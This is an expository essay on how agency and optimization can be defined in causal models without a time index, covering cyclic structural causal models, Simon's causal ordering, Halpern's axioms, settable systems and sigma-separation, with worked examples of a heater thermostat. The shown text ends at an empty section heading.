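# Defining agency and optimization in causal models without a fixed time ordering

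## Time steps, causal models and equilibrium

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is a system that acts on its surroundings, usually based on what it observes and in pursuit of some goal. Optimization is a broader idea, since a system optimizes when it tends to bring about outcomes that rank high in some order of preference, whether or not any part of it is an agent. Researchers want mathematical definitions of both, partly so that they don't have to rely on intuition to judge whether a given computer program has goals. Most proposed definitions divide time into steps, and the agent observes and acts in each step. A smaller body of work does without time steps and describes a system by its causal structure, which specifies which quantities depend on which and what would change if someone altered one of them.

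Neither approach has produced an agreed definition. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) criticizes reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards, for having a standard mathematical model of the environment but none of the agent. *Math for AI safety* (2026) offers only a start toward a definition. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) proposes a working list of ingredients, including goals, memory and a policy, but leaves a rigorous formal model to future research.

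### The agent loop

The standard picture comes from a textbook chapter by Sutton and Barto (2018), *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. At step t the agent receives a description of the environment's state, S_t, and selects an action, A_t. One step later it receives a number, the reward R_{t+1}, and finds itself in a new state, S_{t+1}. The whole interaction is a single sequence:

S_0, A_0, R_1, S_1, A_1, R_2, S_2, A_2, R_3, …

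A function p(s′, r | s, a) gives the probability of the next state s′ and reward r for each current state s and action a. Informally, the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible over the whole sequence. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent, has the same basic structure. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes each of AIXI's actions as a function of all earlier actions, observations and rewards, and each new observation and reward as a function of that history plus the latest action.

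This loop requires time steps to be ordered, but not evenly spaced. Sutton and Barto use discrete steps to keep things simple, and they note that a step can be any successive stage of decision making rather than a fixed interval of real time. Poole and Mackworth (2023) state the ordering requirement explicitly in *Agents and Environments*, a section of another widely used textbook. They let T be the set of time points and write: "Assume that T is totally ordered." This means that one of any two different time points comes before the other. The assumption lets them say what an agent can know, since its command at time t may depend only on what it has perceived up to t.

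The same section allows an agent to observe and act at the same time, which it describes as useful when the steps are long enough. But if a step lasts an hour, a thermostat can read the room's temperature and set the heater, and the heater can change the temperature, all within that step. Temperature and heat then depend on each other at the same value of t, which the sequence above cannot represent.

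### Causal models, with and without cycles

A structural causal model (SCM) does have a place for it. An SCM is a set of equations, one per variable, each giving that variable as a function of others and of random noise. Here is one for the heated room, with the noise left out for now:

T = 5 + H
H = 0.5 (20 − T)

From here on, T is the room's temperature in degrees Celsius, and H is the number of degrees the heater adds to it. Without heating, the room is at 5°C. The heater is set to 20°C and adds 0.5 degrees for every degree the room is below that setting. This factor of 0.5 is the gain.

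*Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (Bongers, Forré and colleagues, 2021) uses equations of the general form x_i = f_i(x, e), where x stands for all the model's variables and e for the noise, which has a known probability distribution. The causal graph has an arrow from one variable to another wherever the second variable's equation actually depends on the first. In the heater model, one arrow runs from T to H and another from H back to T. These arrows form a closed path, which makes the model cyclic; a model with no closed path is acyclic. Most causal inference assumes acyclic models because one can compute their variables in order, starting with those that have no causes inside the model, then their effects, and so on down the graph. Feedback removes that order, as *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) notes, so the modeller has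 to add conditions which guarantee that the equations have exactly one solution.

A solution is an assignment of values that satisfies all the equations at once. Substituting the heater's equation into the room's gives T = 15 − 0.5T, so the only solution is T = 10 and H = 5. If the weather adds random noise E to the first equation, the solution becomes T = 10 + 2E/3 and H = 5 − E/3. There is still exactly one solution for each value of E, a property called unique solvability. When E = −3, the room cools to 8, whereas it would have cooled to 7 with the heater stuck at 5.

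An intervention replaces a variable's equation, for example by a constant, and leaves the other equations as they are. Two interventions on the heater model, each followed by solving the equations again, give these results:

| | Equation for T | Equation for H | T | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 5 + H | 0.5 (20 − T) | 10 | 5 |
| H set to 8 | 5 + H | 8 | 13 | 8 |
| T set to 4 | 4 | 0.5 (20 − T) | 4 | 8 |

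The heater puts out 8 in both of the last two rows, but the temperatures are nine degrees apart. In one row, somebody has overridden the heater, and the room warms up. In the other, somebody holds the room at 4 (with an open window and a cooling unit, say), so the heater's output doesn't change the temperature.

This is why each equation has to be labelled with its variable. Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf (2013) make this point about equilibrium equations in general in *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models*, and the heater is an example. Rearranged, the two equations are T − H = 5 and T + 2H = 20, which give T = 10 and H = 5. To set H to 8, we have to remove one of them, but algebra alone doesn't determine which. Removing the heater's equation, T + 2H = 20, gives a temperature of 13, while removing the room's equation, T − H = 5, gives 4.

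Mooij (2026) argues in *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models* that for some systems at equilibrium even the labels are not enough, because different physical manipulations can enforce the same value of a variable but have different effects. In the heated room, for example, one can get an output of 8 by overriding the heater or by chilling the room until the heater reaches 8 on its own. The remedy is a notation that specifies which equation an intervention replaces, as well as the variable and the value.

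### Where the loop settles

So far the number 10 is only the answer to a pair of equations. What does it have to do with a real room, in which things happen one after another? One interpretation treats the equations as update rules. The heater reads the present temperature, H_t = 0.5 (20 − T_t), and its output fixes the next one, T_{t+1} = 5 + H_t. Starting from a cold room:

| Step t | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
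|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T_t | 5 | 12.5 | 8.75 | 10.63 | 9.69 |
| H_t | 7.5 | 3.75 | 5.63 | 4.69 | 5.16 |

Each step halves the difference between the room's temperature and 10 and flips its sign, so the temperature alternates above and below 10 as it approaches it. A room that starts at exactly 10 stays there, so 10 is an equilibrium, a state that a process does not leave once it is in it. The causal graph of this unrolled version runs T_0 → H_0 → T_1 → H_1 and so on, with no cycles. The interventions also carry over to this version. If the heater is held at 8 from the start, the room's temperature is 13 from step 1 on.

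The other interpretation uses continuous time. Each variable drifts toward the value on the right-hand side of its equation, at a speed proportional to the gap, and the drifting stops when both equations hold. Mooij and colleagues derive the causal model from differential equations in this way, and they show that quite different dynamics can lead to the same SCM. The equilibrium description therefore leaves out information about the process, such as how fast it converges, and can also leave out whether it converges at all. Desai, Parimi and Singh (2026), in *Feedback, condensation and induced confounding*, describe a digital thermostat tuned so aggressively that its valve swings ever more widely while the solution of the equilibrium equations stays the same. A solution is a state where the loop could rest. Further conditions determine whether a solution exists and whether the loop is stable,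 meaning that it returns there after a small disturbance.

One might object that cyclic models are only shorthand, and that a careful modeller should always unroll them over time. Kalinin (2026), in *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs*, takes roughly this view of physical systems in which influences need time to travel, and treats a cycle among variables at one instant as an artifact of leaving time out. Bongers and colleagues accept the premise, at least for feedback in markets and similar systems, where they say the underlying process has an acyclic structure over time. The objection is right for the heater. But the unrolled model must also specify the length of a step and the order in which room and heater are updated. The two equations don't include these facts, and sometimes nobody can supply them.

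### Three ways for a time order to be missing

In the mildest case, feedback runs faster than the measurements, so events have an order but the data do not show it. Saha, Rathore and Garain (2025), in *Cyclic Counterfactuals under Shift-Scale Interventions*, hold that cyclic models suit such systems when equilibrium is of interest or when measurements are slower than the fastest feedback loop. Their examples include gene regulation, hormone systems and markets. Each measurement records a system that has settled or nearly settled, and the model relates one settled state to another.

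A network of computers poses a different problem, because each machine has its own sequence of events but the machines share no clock. Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, used three rules to define "happened before" in such a system. An earlier event in a process happened before a later event in the same process. The sending of a message happened before its receipt. And if a happened before b, and b before c, then a happened before c. Suppose the controller in one house reads its thermometer and then sends a message to the controller next door, which receives the message and turns its own heater down. The first controller's reading happened before the second turned its heater down. But if the second controller also took a reading before the message arrived, no rule orders the two readings. The result is a partial order, in which some pairs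 of events have no order. In a later note on the paper, Lamport traced the idea to special relativity, where observers can disagree about which of two events came first, and one event precedes another only if it can causally affect it. This ordering has no cycles, but it lacks the single index t that the agent loop attaches to everything.

The third case, which Demski and Garrabrant discuss, involves agents that share a world with copies or trustworthy predictions of themselves, and has little to do with timing. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor fills a box or leaves it empty according to its forecast of what a person will later choose. The box's contents are fixed before the choice but still depend on it, because the forecast tracks the reasoning that produces the choice. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two identical programs decide without communicating, but each must still consider whether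 its decision determines the other's.

The heater can also be made to do this by replacing its thermometer with an accurate forecast, so that the controller sets H from the temperature its own output will produce. The two equations are the same as before, with T now standing for the forecast, and the only self-consistent forecast is 10. But the system need not overshoot this value or approach it gradually. The forecast depends logically on the output, and dividing the hour into smaller steps does not turn this dependence into an ordinary sequence of causes.

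### Four questions for any formalism

Formalisms without a time index differ greatly in what they can express. Four questions reveal the differences that matter for agency.

1. **Does each intervention have a definite result?** In the heater model, both interventions above do. Cyclic models in general offer no such guarantee. Bongers and colleagues give the simplest failures: if x₁ = x₂ and x₂ = x₁, any number will do, and if x₁ = x₂ + 1 and x₂ = x₁, none will. A model with exactly one solution can also lose it under an intervention. This matters for agency because choosing an action means comparing what would follow from each alternative.

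2. **Can the formalism express that behaviour depends on its consequences?** Any notion of goal-directedness, according to *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026), requires asking what the supposed agent would have done differently to achieve its goal if its circumstances had been different. Suppose an electrician miswires the heater so that it cools the room, and the first equation becomes T = 5 − H. With the heater's rule as it was, the solution is T = −10 and H = 15: the device runs three times as hard as before and freezes the room. A person trying to reach 20 degrees would have switched it off. To describe that difference, a model has to treat the rule itself as something that could vary with the wiring, and the two heater equations do not (definitions from 2022 and 2023 deny that a thermostat is an agent on grounds of this kind).

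3. **Can it tell a pursued target from an accidental resting point?** The room settles at 10, while the dial stands at 20. Nothing in the equations marks 20 as a goal. Take away the heater and put in a thin wall with a neighbour's flat behind it, kept at 20 degrees. Heat flows through the wall in proportion to the difference in temperature, so H = 0.5 (20 − T) again, with the same solution and the same response to both interventions in the table. Few people would say that the wall is trying to do anything.

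4. **Does it fit asynchronous or self-referential systems?** An asynchronous system is one whose parts act without a shared clock, like Lamport's computers, and a self-referential one depends on predictions or copies of itself. A formalism can manage one and not the other. Equilibrium equations give the self-forecasting heater its consistent answer, but they leave out which messages have arrived when a controller acts. A partial order of events keeps track of the messages, and has no arrow to draw from a choice back to an earlier prediction of it.

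## Simultaneous equations and the first causal models with optimizers, 1953 to 2009

The first attempts to find causes and effects in equations without a time index came from economics. By the 1940s economists described markets with equations that all hold at once, such as one for supply and one for demand, and wanted to know what would happen if a policy changed one of them. Herbert Simon, an economist who later helped to found AI research, published a formal definition of causal order in 1953. As Fennell recounts in *A Philosophical Analysis of Causality in Econometrics* (2005), philosophy was then dominated by logical positivists, who dismissed talk of causes as metaphysics. Simon tried to make causation respectable by defining it through a procedure that anyone could carry out on a set of equations.

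### Simon's causal ordering

Simon's procedure uses only the list of equations and the variables that occur in each. A set of equations is self-contained if it has exactly as many unknowns as equations and no subset of it has more equations than unknowns. The procedure is to find the smallest self-contained sets, solve them, substitute the results into the remaining equations, and repeat. Variables solved in one round are causes of the later variables whose equations they appear in.

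Take the heated room again. Let U be the temperature the room would have without heating, and C the daily cost of heating, at 3 euros per degree:

1. U = 5
2. T = U + H
3. H = 0.5 (20 − T)
4. C = 3H

Equation 1 has one unknown, so it is self-contained and gives U = 5. After substitution, equations 2 and 3 both contain T and H. Neither can be solved alone, but together they give T = 10 and H = 5. Equation 4 then gives C = 15. The causal order is U, then T and H, then C, with no order between T and H. In a model without feedback, every set has one equation, and the method also shows which variable each equation determines. It can't do that in a loop, so it doesn't show which equation to remove when someone overrides the heater.

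Yumi Iwasaki and Simon, who brought the method into AI in the 1980s, found that the order depends on which variables are external, meaning that their values come from outside the system. In Equation 2 on its own, T is the effect if U and H are external, but H is the effect if U and T are external, although the physics is the same. Kalinin makes the same point about the gas law, PV = nRT. The equation has no built-in direction, so which variable counts as the effect depends on which ones the experimenter holds fixed.

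Suppose the heater gets a better controller that keeps adjusting its output for as long as the room is above or below 20 degrees, which engineers call integral control. It stops adjusting only when T = 20, so this equation replaces equation 3. The procedure now gives U = 5 and T = 20 first, then H = 15, then C = 45. The heater's output comes after the temperature, even though the heater warms the room. Desai and colleagues show that controllers with integral action generally come last in the equilibrium ordering of their loops, and that their tuning has no effect on where the loop settles.

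The target comes first here and the action follows from it, but this ordering is not a formal mark of a goal, because a bucket of melting ice has it too. The water stays at 0°C while any ice remains, and the heat it absorbs depends on that temperature and on the room around it.

The causal ordering also depends on how the equations are written. Adding equation 4 to equation 1 gives U + C − 3H = 5. If this replaces equation 1, the solution is the same, but no smaller set of equations is self-contained any more, so all four variables are unordered. To solve this, Fennell interprets each equation as a mechanism that stays the same when someone intervenes on another. The combined equation fails this test because it mixes the weather with the price of gas. This seems to me a correct reading of Simon, but it means the algorithm only derives an ordering from causal information that the modeller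 supplied by choosing the equations.

Fennell also reports the historian Kevin Hoover's view that Simon's paper helped end causal talk in economics. Simon had equated his causal ordering with the conditions for identification, under which data can reveal an equation's unknown coefficients. Later economists discussed those conditions instead of causes.

### Can a cause be simultaneous with its effect?

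Economists also disagreed about whether a loop of equations could be causal. The statistician Herman Wold preferred models whose equations can be solved one after another, because people react to things that have already happened. On this view, a cycle is shorthand for a process with time lags. Economists who used simultaneous equations, many of them at the Cowles Commission, a US research group, let supply and demand determine price and quantity together.

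Simultaneous equations can give a market's equilibrium without showing whether the market would reach it. Suppose that in a grain market with price p and harvest q, buyers pay p = 12 − q and farmers supply q = p/2. The solution is a price of 8 and a harvest of 4. But farmers sow before they know the price, so a more faithful model might have them respond to last year's. Starting from a price of 12, the next harvests are then 6, 3 and 4.5, and the prices are 6, 9 and 7.5, approaching 8. If farmers respond more strongly, with q = 2p, the simultaneous equations still have one solution, a price of 4 and a harvest of 8. With the lag, however, prices move away from 4. A price of 5 leads to a harvest of 10 and a price of 2, then to a harvest of 4 and a price of 8, and then to a harvest of 16, which is more than buyers will take at any price.

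There are also arguments for simultaneous equations. Economists derive their models from assumptions about preferences, resources and market structure, and the economist Stephen LeRoy points out that these derivations contain no causal arrows. Some markets also do set price and quantity together. In the opening auction of a stock exchange, traders submit orders stating how much they would buy or sell at each price, and the exchange then computes one price and one volume. The orders come before the result, but there is no lag between the price and the volume for a model to leave out.

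Robert Strotz and Wold took a more conciliatory position in a joint paper in 1960. According to Halpern's *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning* (2000), they argued that models with feedback have a causal meaning under some reasonable interpretations. They also proposed the operation now called an intervention, which they called "wiping out".

Halpern describes two such interpretations. The solutions may represent equilibria among interdependent quantities, such as populations of rabbits and wolves, or the equations may be timeless versions of equations with lags. The lagged process need not reach a solution. In one of Halpern's examples, X = Y and Y = −X, where each variable can be −1, 0 or 1, the only solution is X = Y = 0. But if each variable responds to the other's previous value, a process that starts at (1, 1) moves to (1, −1), (−1, −1) and (−1, 1), then returns to (1, 1) and repeats the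 cycle forever.

For some systems the dispute makes no practical difference. Mooij and colleagues show that if a process is stable both before and after an intervention, intervening on the process and waiting for it to settle gives the same result as replacing the equilibrium equation and solving. The choice between these methods matters when the process isn't stable, and it matters in a different way for systems that keep fluctuating. Poole and Crowley (2013), in *Cyclic Causal Models with Discrete Variables*, interpret a cycle as the long-run distribution of a random process, and that distribution can depend on the order in which the variables are updated.

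### Halpern's axioms for models with feedback

Halpern asked which rules of causal reasoning survive when an intervention has no solution or several. He considered acyclic models, models with exactly one solution under every intervention, and models with no restriction. For each class he found axioms from which one can prove every statement, in a suitable formal language, that holds throughout the class. For models with exactly one solution, the main axioms are:

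- Definiteness: after any intervention, each variable has some value.
- Effectiveness: after an intervention that sets X to x, X equals x.
- Composition: if W would have the value w anyway, setting it to w changes nothing else.
- Reversibility: if setting W to w gives Y = y, and setting Y to y gives W = w, then both values hold without either intervention.

The reversibility rule deals with feedback. In the heated room, fixing the heater's output at 5 gives a temperature of 10, and fixing the temperature at 10 gives an output of 5. By this rule, the undisturbed room has a temperature of 10 and an output of 5. Acyclic models also obey an axiom that rules out loops of influence of any length. Banning only loops between two variables would not be enough, since Halpern constructs a model in which one variable affects a second, the second affects a third, and the third affects the first, but no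 two affect each other.

When the equations have several solutions after an intervention, the intervention has no single result. For example, if X = Y and Y = X, and both must be 0 or 1, the solutions are (0, 0) and (1, 1). "X is 0 or 1" holds in both solutions, but "X is 0" and "X is 1" each hold in only one. Halpern therefore uses a language that distinguishes what holds in all solutions from what holds in some. Reversibility needs the extra condition that the results of the two interventions also agree on all the remaining variables, because otherwise they might come from different solutions.

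Leaving variables out also becomes risky. In a model with only X and Y, setting X to 0 fixes Y, because Y's equation is a function of X. If a third variable Z forms a loop with Y, setting X to 0 may leave both values of Y possible, and someone who never mentions Z can still see this effect.

When an intervention has no solution, every claim about all its solutions is true because there are no counterexamples. An agent that chose the action with the best outcome "in every solution" could therefore prefer an action with no consistent outcome. A usable prediction has to include the claim that a solution exists. If there are several, the agent also needs a rule for selecting one or a way to weigh the best and worst cases.

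### Settable systems

White and Chalak (2009), in *Settable Systems*, wanted a causal framework for optimization, equilibrium and learning. They objected that Judea Pearl's standard causal model requires its equations to have exactly one solution, and that Halpern's generalization no longer provides a function from interventions to outcomes. They therefore split each variable into a setting X(1), the value imposed on it, and a response X(0), the value it takes when it is free. The equation for one variable's response contains the settings of other variables, so no quantity has to be both a setting and a response.

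The modeller then divides the variables into blocks, which White and Chalak call a partition. The variables in a block respond jointly to the settings of everything outside it. In general form, the responses Y_b of block b satisfy

r_b(Y_b, Z_b, ω; a) = 0,

where Z_b stands for the settings outside the block, ω for randomness, and a for the attributes. Attributes are fixed features of the system, such as the available actions and the payoff functions. The function r_b comes from a governing principle, usually optimization or equilibrium. An intervention is a change from one setting to another, and its direct effect is the resulting change in the response.

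Two firms choosing how much to produce make a simple example. They make the same product in quantities q₁ and q₂, have no costs, and sell at a price of 12 − q₁ − q₂. Firm 1's profit is q₁(12 − q₁ − q₂). Its derivative with respect to q₁ is 12 − 2q₁ − q₂, and setting this to zero gives the best response

q₁ = (12 − q₂)/2.

Firm 2's best response has the same form. The results depend on which firms are free to respond:

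| Free to respond | Setting | Response | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | q₂ = 4 | q₁ = 4 | 4 |
| Firm 1 | q₂ = 6 | q₁ = 3 | 3 |
| Firm 2 | q₁ = 3 | q₂ = 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Both firms | none | q₁ = 4, q₂ = 4 | 4 |

Changing q₂ from 4 to 6 has a direct effect of −1 on q₁, which falls from 4 to 3. The new quantities are not an equilibrium, because firm 2 would rather produce 4.5 if firm 1 produced 3. In the only equilibrium, both firms produce 4.

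An ordinary cyclic model gives the same numbers, but White and Chalak interpret the loop differently. One causal graph has an arrow from q₂ to q₁, for the case where firm 1 responds, and another has the reverse arrow. Laying one graph over the other produces a cycle, which they call an artifact of the superimposition. On this account the cycle combines the answers to two separate what-if questions and does not represent simultaneous influence or hidden lags.

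The framework matters more in games without exactly one equilibrium. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. Each player has a best response to either side, but no pair of choices is a best response for both, so the joint block may not be well defined even though the single-player blocks are. In another standard game, a couple would rather go out together than apart, but one prefers boxing and the other opera. Going to either event together is an equilibrium, so a joint response requires a selection rule, which White and Chalak include among the attributes.

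Halpern's axioms already guarantee a unique value for any one variable once all the others are set, which covers the single-player blocks. Settable systems add a way to describe larger blocks and to state the selection rule explicitly, but they don't supply the rule. For the couple, White and Chalak find both equilibria equally compelling, so there is no convention for choosing between them.

The same device works for a learning program. Suppose the program predicts Y as α + βX and chooses the weights α and β to minimize the average squared error. If X is always 2 and Y averages 10, every pair with α + 2β = 10 minimizes the error. Pearl's model doesn't apply because there are infinitely many such pairs. In a settable system, fixing β at 3 gives the response α = 4. When both weights are free, White and Chalak choose the pair that is simplest to represent and compute, here α = 10 and β = 0.

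None of this explains how firms or programs reach their optimal responses. To model that process, White and Chalak reintroduce time, representing a learning algorithm with a separate unit for each agent, decision and time step. Earlier values determine later ones, so the model has no cycles. Under suitable conditions the process converges to an equilibrium, but the static model alone doesn't guarantee this. With four firms, for example, convergence can depend on when each firm adjusts.

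### Optimization as an assumption

A settable system can describe behaviour that depends on its consequences. If the 12 in the price formula becomes a variable and rises to 18, firm 1's best response becomes (18 − q₂)/2, and each firm's equilibrium quantity rises to 6. The miswired heater's rule, by contrast, stayed the same when its effect on the room changed. But the firm adjusts only because the modeller has assumed that it maximizes profit. The payoff function is an attribute, and attributes cannot be causes in the framework.

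Dadgostari and Nazemi (2026), in *Equilibrium Causal Games*, relax that restriction. They allow interventions on an action, a payoff function, the set of players or the selection rule, and solve the game again after each one. The two firms show why it helps to distinguish changing a payoff from forcing an action. A subsidy of 3 per unit changes firm 1's best response to (15 − q₂)/2, and the new equilibrium is 6 and 3. Forcing firm 1 to produce 6 gives the same quantities. But if firm 2 is then held at 5, firm 1 cuts its output to 5 under the subsidy, while it stays at 6 if forced. Causal games, a related framework, leave the choice among equilibria open. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, use them to ask what holds in every equilibrium.

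These models all start with agents and payoffs, so they cannot by themselves detect an optimizer. White and Chalak deliberately allow agents and decision problems to include physical systems that minimize energy or maximize entropy. Mathematically, any response function r(z) is the best response for an agent whose payoff from y is −(y − r(z))², since this payoff is highest when y = r(z). The wall beside the neighbour's heated flat can therefore be described as maximizing −(H − 0.5(20 − T))² with the heat it lets through. To separate the firm from the wall, a definition would have to restrict which payoff functions count, and settable systems do not restrict them.

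## The theory of cyclic structural causal models, 1995 to 2026

By the 1990s, statisticians and computer scientists had a well-developed theory of acyclic causal models, and some of them asked how much of it still holds when variables form loops. They made no assumptions about firms, payoffs or optimizers. They studied questions that a timeless definition of an agent depends on: whether the equations have a solution, whether an intervention has one definite result, which variables are independent of each other, and when one can leave a variable out of the model.

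### Loops with no solution and loops with many

Even a cyclic model with one variable can have no solution. If x must be 0 or 1 and x = 1 − x, then x = 0 requires x = 1, and x = 1 requires x = 0. The loop x = y and y = x allows both (0, 0) and (1, 1), but it doesn't fix a probability distribution either, since x could be 1 always, never, or half the time.

A real device can have the first problem. Take the miswired heater, which cools the room by H degrees, and raise its gain from 0.5 to 1:

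T = 5 − H
H = 20 − T

Substitution gives T = T − 15, which no temperature satisfies. Each degree of cooling makes the device cool by one degree more, so the temperature keeps falling. Each H gives exactly one T and each T exactly one H, but the two equations have no joint solution. Intervening on either variable makes the system solvable. For example, holding H at 8 brings the room to −3.

### Independence in a graph with loops

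In an acyclic model, one can tell from the graph alone that certain variables must be statistically independent. The standard test is d-separation. To find out whether A and B are independent for someone who already knows C:

1. Delete every variable except A, B, C and their ancestors, meaning the variables from which a chain of arrows leads to them.
2. Draw a line between any two variables that share a direct effect.
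3. Ignore the directions of the arrows.

If every remaining path from A to B runs through C, then A and B are independent given C.

Spirtes (1995), in *Directed Cyclic Graphical Representations of Feedback Models*, proved that this test also works for linear models with loops, as long as the noise terms are independent. It can fail when the equations are non-linear. In Spirtes's example, X and Y are independent random numbers that set the strength of the two halves of a loop between Z and W:

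Z = Y·W + noise
W = X·Z + noise

X and Y are dependent given Z and W, even though d-separation implies they should be independent, since every path between them runs through Z or W. Solving the loop requires dividing by 1 − XY, so the joint probability density contains the factor |1 − XY|, which can't be written as a function of X times a function of Y. In a linear model the corresponding factor is a constant, so it doesn't create this dependence, and in an acyclic model it is always 1.

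Spirtes fixed this by redrawing the graph before testing it. He erased the arrows inside each loop, put the loop's members in an arbitrary order, and drew an arrow from each member to every later one. He then drew an arrow from each outside cause of any member to all the members. In the redrawn graph, X and Y both point to Z, so step 2 joins them, and the test no longer implies that they are independent.

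For discrete variables, Pearl and Dechter (1996), in *Identifying Independencies in Causal Graphs with Feedback*, claimed that d-separation holds whenever the noise determines a unique solution. Neal (2000), in *On Deducing Conditional Independence from d-Separation in Causal Graphs with Feedback*, gave a counterexample. A slightly simplified version has two fair coins and two loops of variables that can be 0 or 1:

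- A = B and B = A.
- D = C. If A is 1 when the coins differ, or 0 when they match, then C = 0. Otherwise C = 1 − D.

The first loop alone allows A to be either 0 or 1. But for each result of the coin tosses, one of those values reduces the second loop to C = 1 − C, which has no solution. The full set of equations therefore has exactly one solution for each result, and A shows whether the coins differ. Anyone who knows A can work out one coin from the other. Yet d-separation implies that the coins are independent given A, because step 1 deletes C and D, which leaves no path between the coins. Turning over one coin by hand also changes A, although no chain of arrows leads from the coins to A.

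It is odd that C and D fix the value of A, since they are its effects and do so only by making the alternative impossible. In a process where each variable responds to its causes, a wrong value of A would stay where it was while C and D flipped back and forth forever. Neal therefore reports a stronger condition, suggested by Pearl, under which d-separation does hold. It requires that some order of updating the variables lead to the unique solution from every starting point, which reintroduces time, at least as a check. The example is also a reason to be wary of any argument that an outcome will happen because it is the only consistent one.

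In 2017, Patrick Forré and Joris Mooij of the University of Amsterdam turned Spirtes's redrawing into a test for the original graph, which they called sigma-separation. In d-separation, knowing a variable in the middle of a chain of arrows blocks that path. In sigma-separation, it blocks the path only if the path's next arrow leaves the variable's loop. In Spirtes's example, knowing W doesn't block the path X → W → Z ← Y, because the arrow from W to Z stays inside the loop. Knowing Z doesn't block it either, because Z is a common effect, and knowing a common effect connects its causes, just as in d-separation. The path is therefore open when both W and Z are known, and the test doesn't imply that X and Y are independent. In the heated room, by contrast, the path from the weather through T and H to the daily cost leaves the loop at H, so someone who knows the heater's output learns nothing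 more about the cost from the weather.

Bongers and colleagues show that sigma-separation is valid when every loop has exactly one solution given its outside causes. It yields fewer independences than d-separation, which remains valid for acyclic models and, under extra conditions, for cyclic models that are linear or discrete. In the discrete case, every set of variables that contains all its own causes must have exactly one solution, which excludes Neal's first loop. Many methods for inferring causal graphs from data carry over to cyclic models with little change. *Constraint-based Causal Discovery for Non-Linear Structural Causal Models* (Forré and Mooij, 2018) gave the first method based on independence tests that handles both loops and non-linear equations.

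Chain graphs instead leave out direction inside the loop. They connect the variables in a block with undirected lines and use arrows only between blocks. The statisticians Steffen Lauritzen and Thomas Richardson showed in 2002 that such graphs can describe certain feedback processes in equilibrium. Under their rules, setting a variable has the same effect on the rest of its block as observing it. That doesn't suit the heated room, where observing a heater output of 8 means the room is at 4 degrees, while forcing the output to 8 brings the room to 13.

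### Unique solvability

Older definitions of an SCM include the random variables, which presupposes that the equations have a solution. Bongers and colleagues instead define an SCM by six components: a list of the model's variables, a list of noise terms, the possible values of the variables, the possible values of the noise terms, the function f, and the probability distribution of the noise. A solution is a set of random variables that satisfies X = f(X, E) with probability 1, and a model need not have one. A model without a solution is still an SCM, and one can intervene on it. The runaway cooler has no solution, but the model that results from holding H at 8 does.

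The central concept is unique solvability with respect to a set O of variables. It requires that, for almost every value of the noise and for every combination of values outside O, the equations for O have exactly one solution. In symbols, there is a function g_O such that

x_O = g_O(x_outside, e) if and only if x_O = f_O(x, e).

A model that is uniquely solvable with respect to one set of variables need not be uniquely solvable with respect to its subsets or supersets. For example, the runaway cooler is uniquely solvable with respect to T and with respect to H, but not with respect to both together.

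The reverse happens with integral control. Its equilibrium condition, 20 − T = 0, doesn't contain H. To turn it into an equation for H, one can write

H = H + (20 − T).

Together with T = 5 + H, this equation has exactly one solution, but on its own it allows every value of H when T is 20 and no value otherwise. The graph shows this as an arrow from H to itself, called a self-cycle. Bongers and colleagues prove that a variable has a self-cycle exactly when the model is not uniquely solvable with respect to that variable alone. A variable can therefore appear on both sides of its equation without having a self-cycle, as in x = 0.5x + 3, where the only solution is x = 6.

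They use the same device for a market where the price moves until demand D equals supply S, with the equation P = P + (D − S). Thomas Richardson and James Robins had argued that no SCM could represent this market. An SCM with self-cycles can, but it has no solution if someone fixes demand and supply at different levels. This fits a price that keeps rising or falling.

Unique solvability also determines when one can safely leave variables out. If a set of variables is uniquely solvable, one can substitute its solution into the other equations, and every intervention on the remaining variables still has the same result. Let U be the temperature without heating and C = 3H the daily cost, as before. Solving the loop between T and H gives H = (20 − U)/3, so the smaller model is just

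C = 20 − U.

It has no loop, and nothing in it represents a thermostat. Whether a model contains anything that could count as an agent can therefore depend on which variables the modeller keeps. With integral control, the modeller can remove T and H together but not H alone, because removing H alone would also remove the requirement that T = 20.

Bongers and colleagues call a model simple if it is uniquely solvable with respect to every subset of its variables. All acyclic models are simple, and so is the correctly wired heater at any positive gain. In a simple model, every intervention has a definite result, removing variables leaves another simple model, and arrows keep their usual causal meaning. This fully answers the worry about interventions without results, but only for simple models. The condition must hold for every combination of values, however rare. Spirtes's example fails it,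 although Bongers and colleagues list the example as simple. Setting X and Y both to 1 leaves Z = W + noise and W = Z + noise, which has no solution unless the two noise terms cancel.

### From differential equations to structural equations

All this takes the equations as given. Mooij and colleagues derive them from a process in continuous time, in which the rate of change of each variable depends on the others:

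dx_i/dt = f_i(x).

To model an intervention on x_i, one adds a corrective term κ(ξ − x_i) to its differential equation and lets the strength κ grow without limit, so that the intervention acts like a perfect thermostat holding x_i at the desired value ξ. In equilibrium every rate is zero, so each differential equation becomes an equation 0 = f_i(x), which keeps the label of the variable whose rate it came from. The right-hand side of the structural equation for x_i is the value at which x_i settles when its causes are held fixed, written as a function of those causes.

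Their main example is a row of weights joined by springs, with friction and with both ends attached to walls. Suppose there are two weights, three identical springs, and walls at positions 0 and 30. Each weight comes to rest halfway between its neighbours:

Q₁ = Q₂/2
Q₂ = (Q₁ + 30)/2

The solution is Q₁ = 10 and Q₂ = 20. Clamping the second weight at 24 moves the first to 12, and clamping the first at 12 moves the second to 21. Each weight is therefore a cause of the other, and the cycle correctly describes what happens to the resting positions, even though pushes take time to travel along the springs.

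The derivation requires the full system to have a single equilibrium and to approach it from every starting point. The same must be true of each partly clamped system used to derive the structural equations. The classic model of rabbits and wolves doesn't meet this requirement. It has an equilibrium with both species present, but from any other starting point with both species, the populations cycle around it forever. *From Deterministic ODEs to Dynamic Structural Causal Models* (2016) handles lasting motion by letting each variable stand for a whole long-run path instead of a single resting value. This keeps the causal equations but puts time back inside the variables.

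### Solutions that a process never reaches

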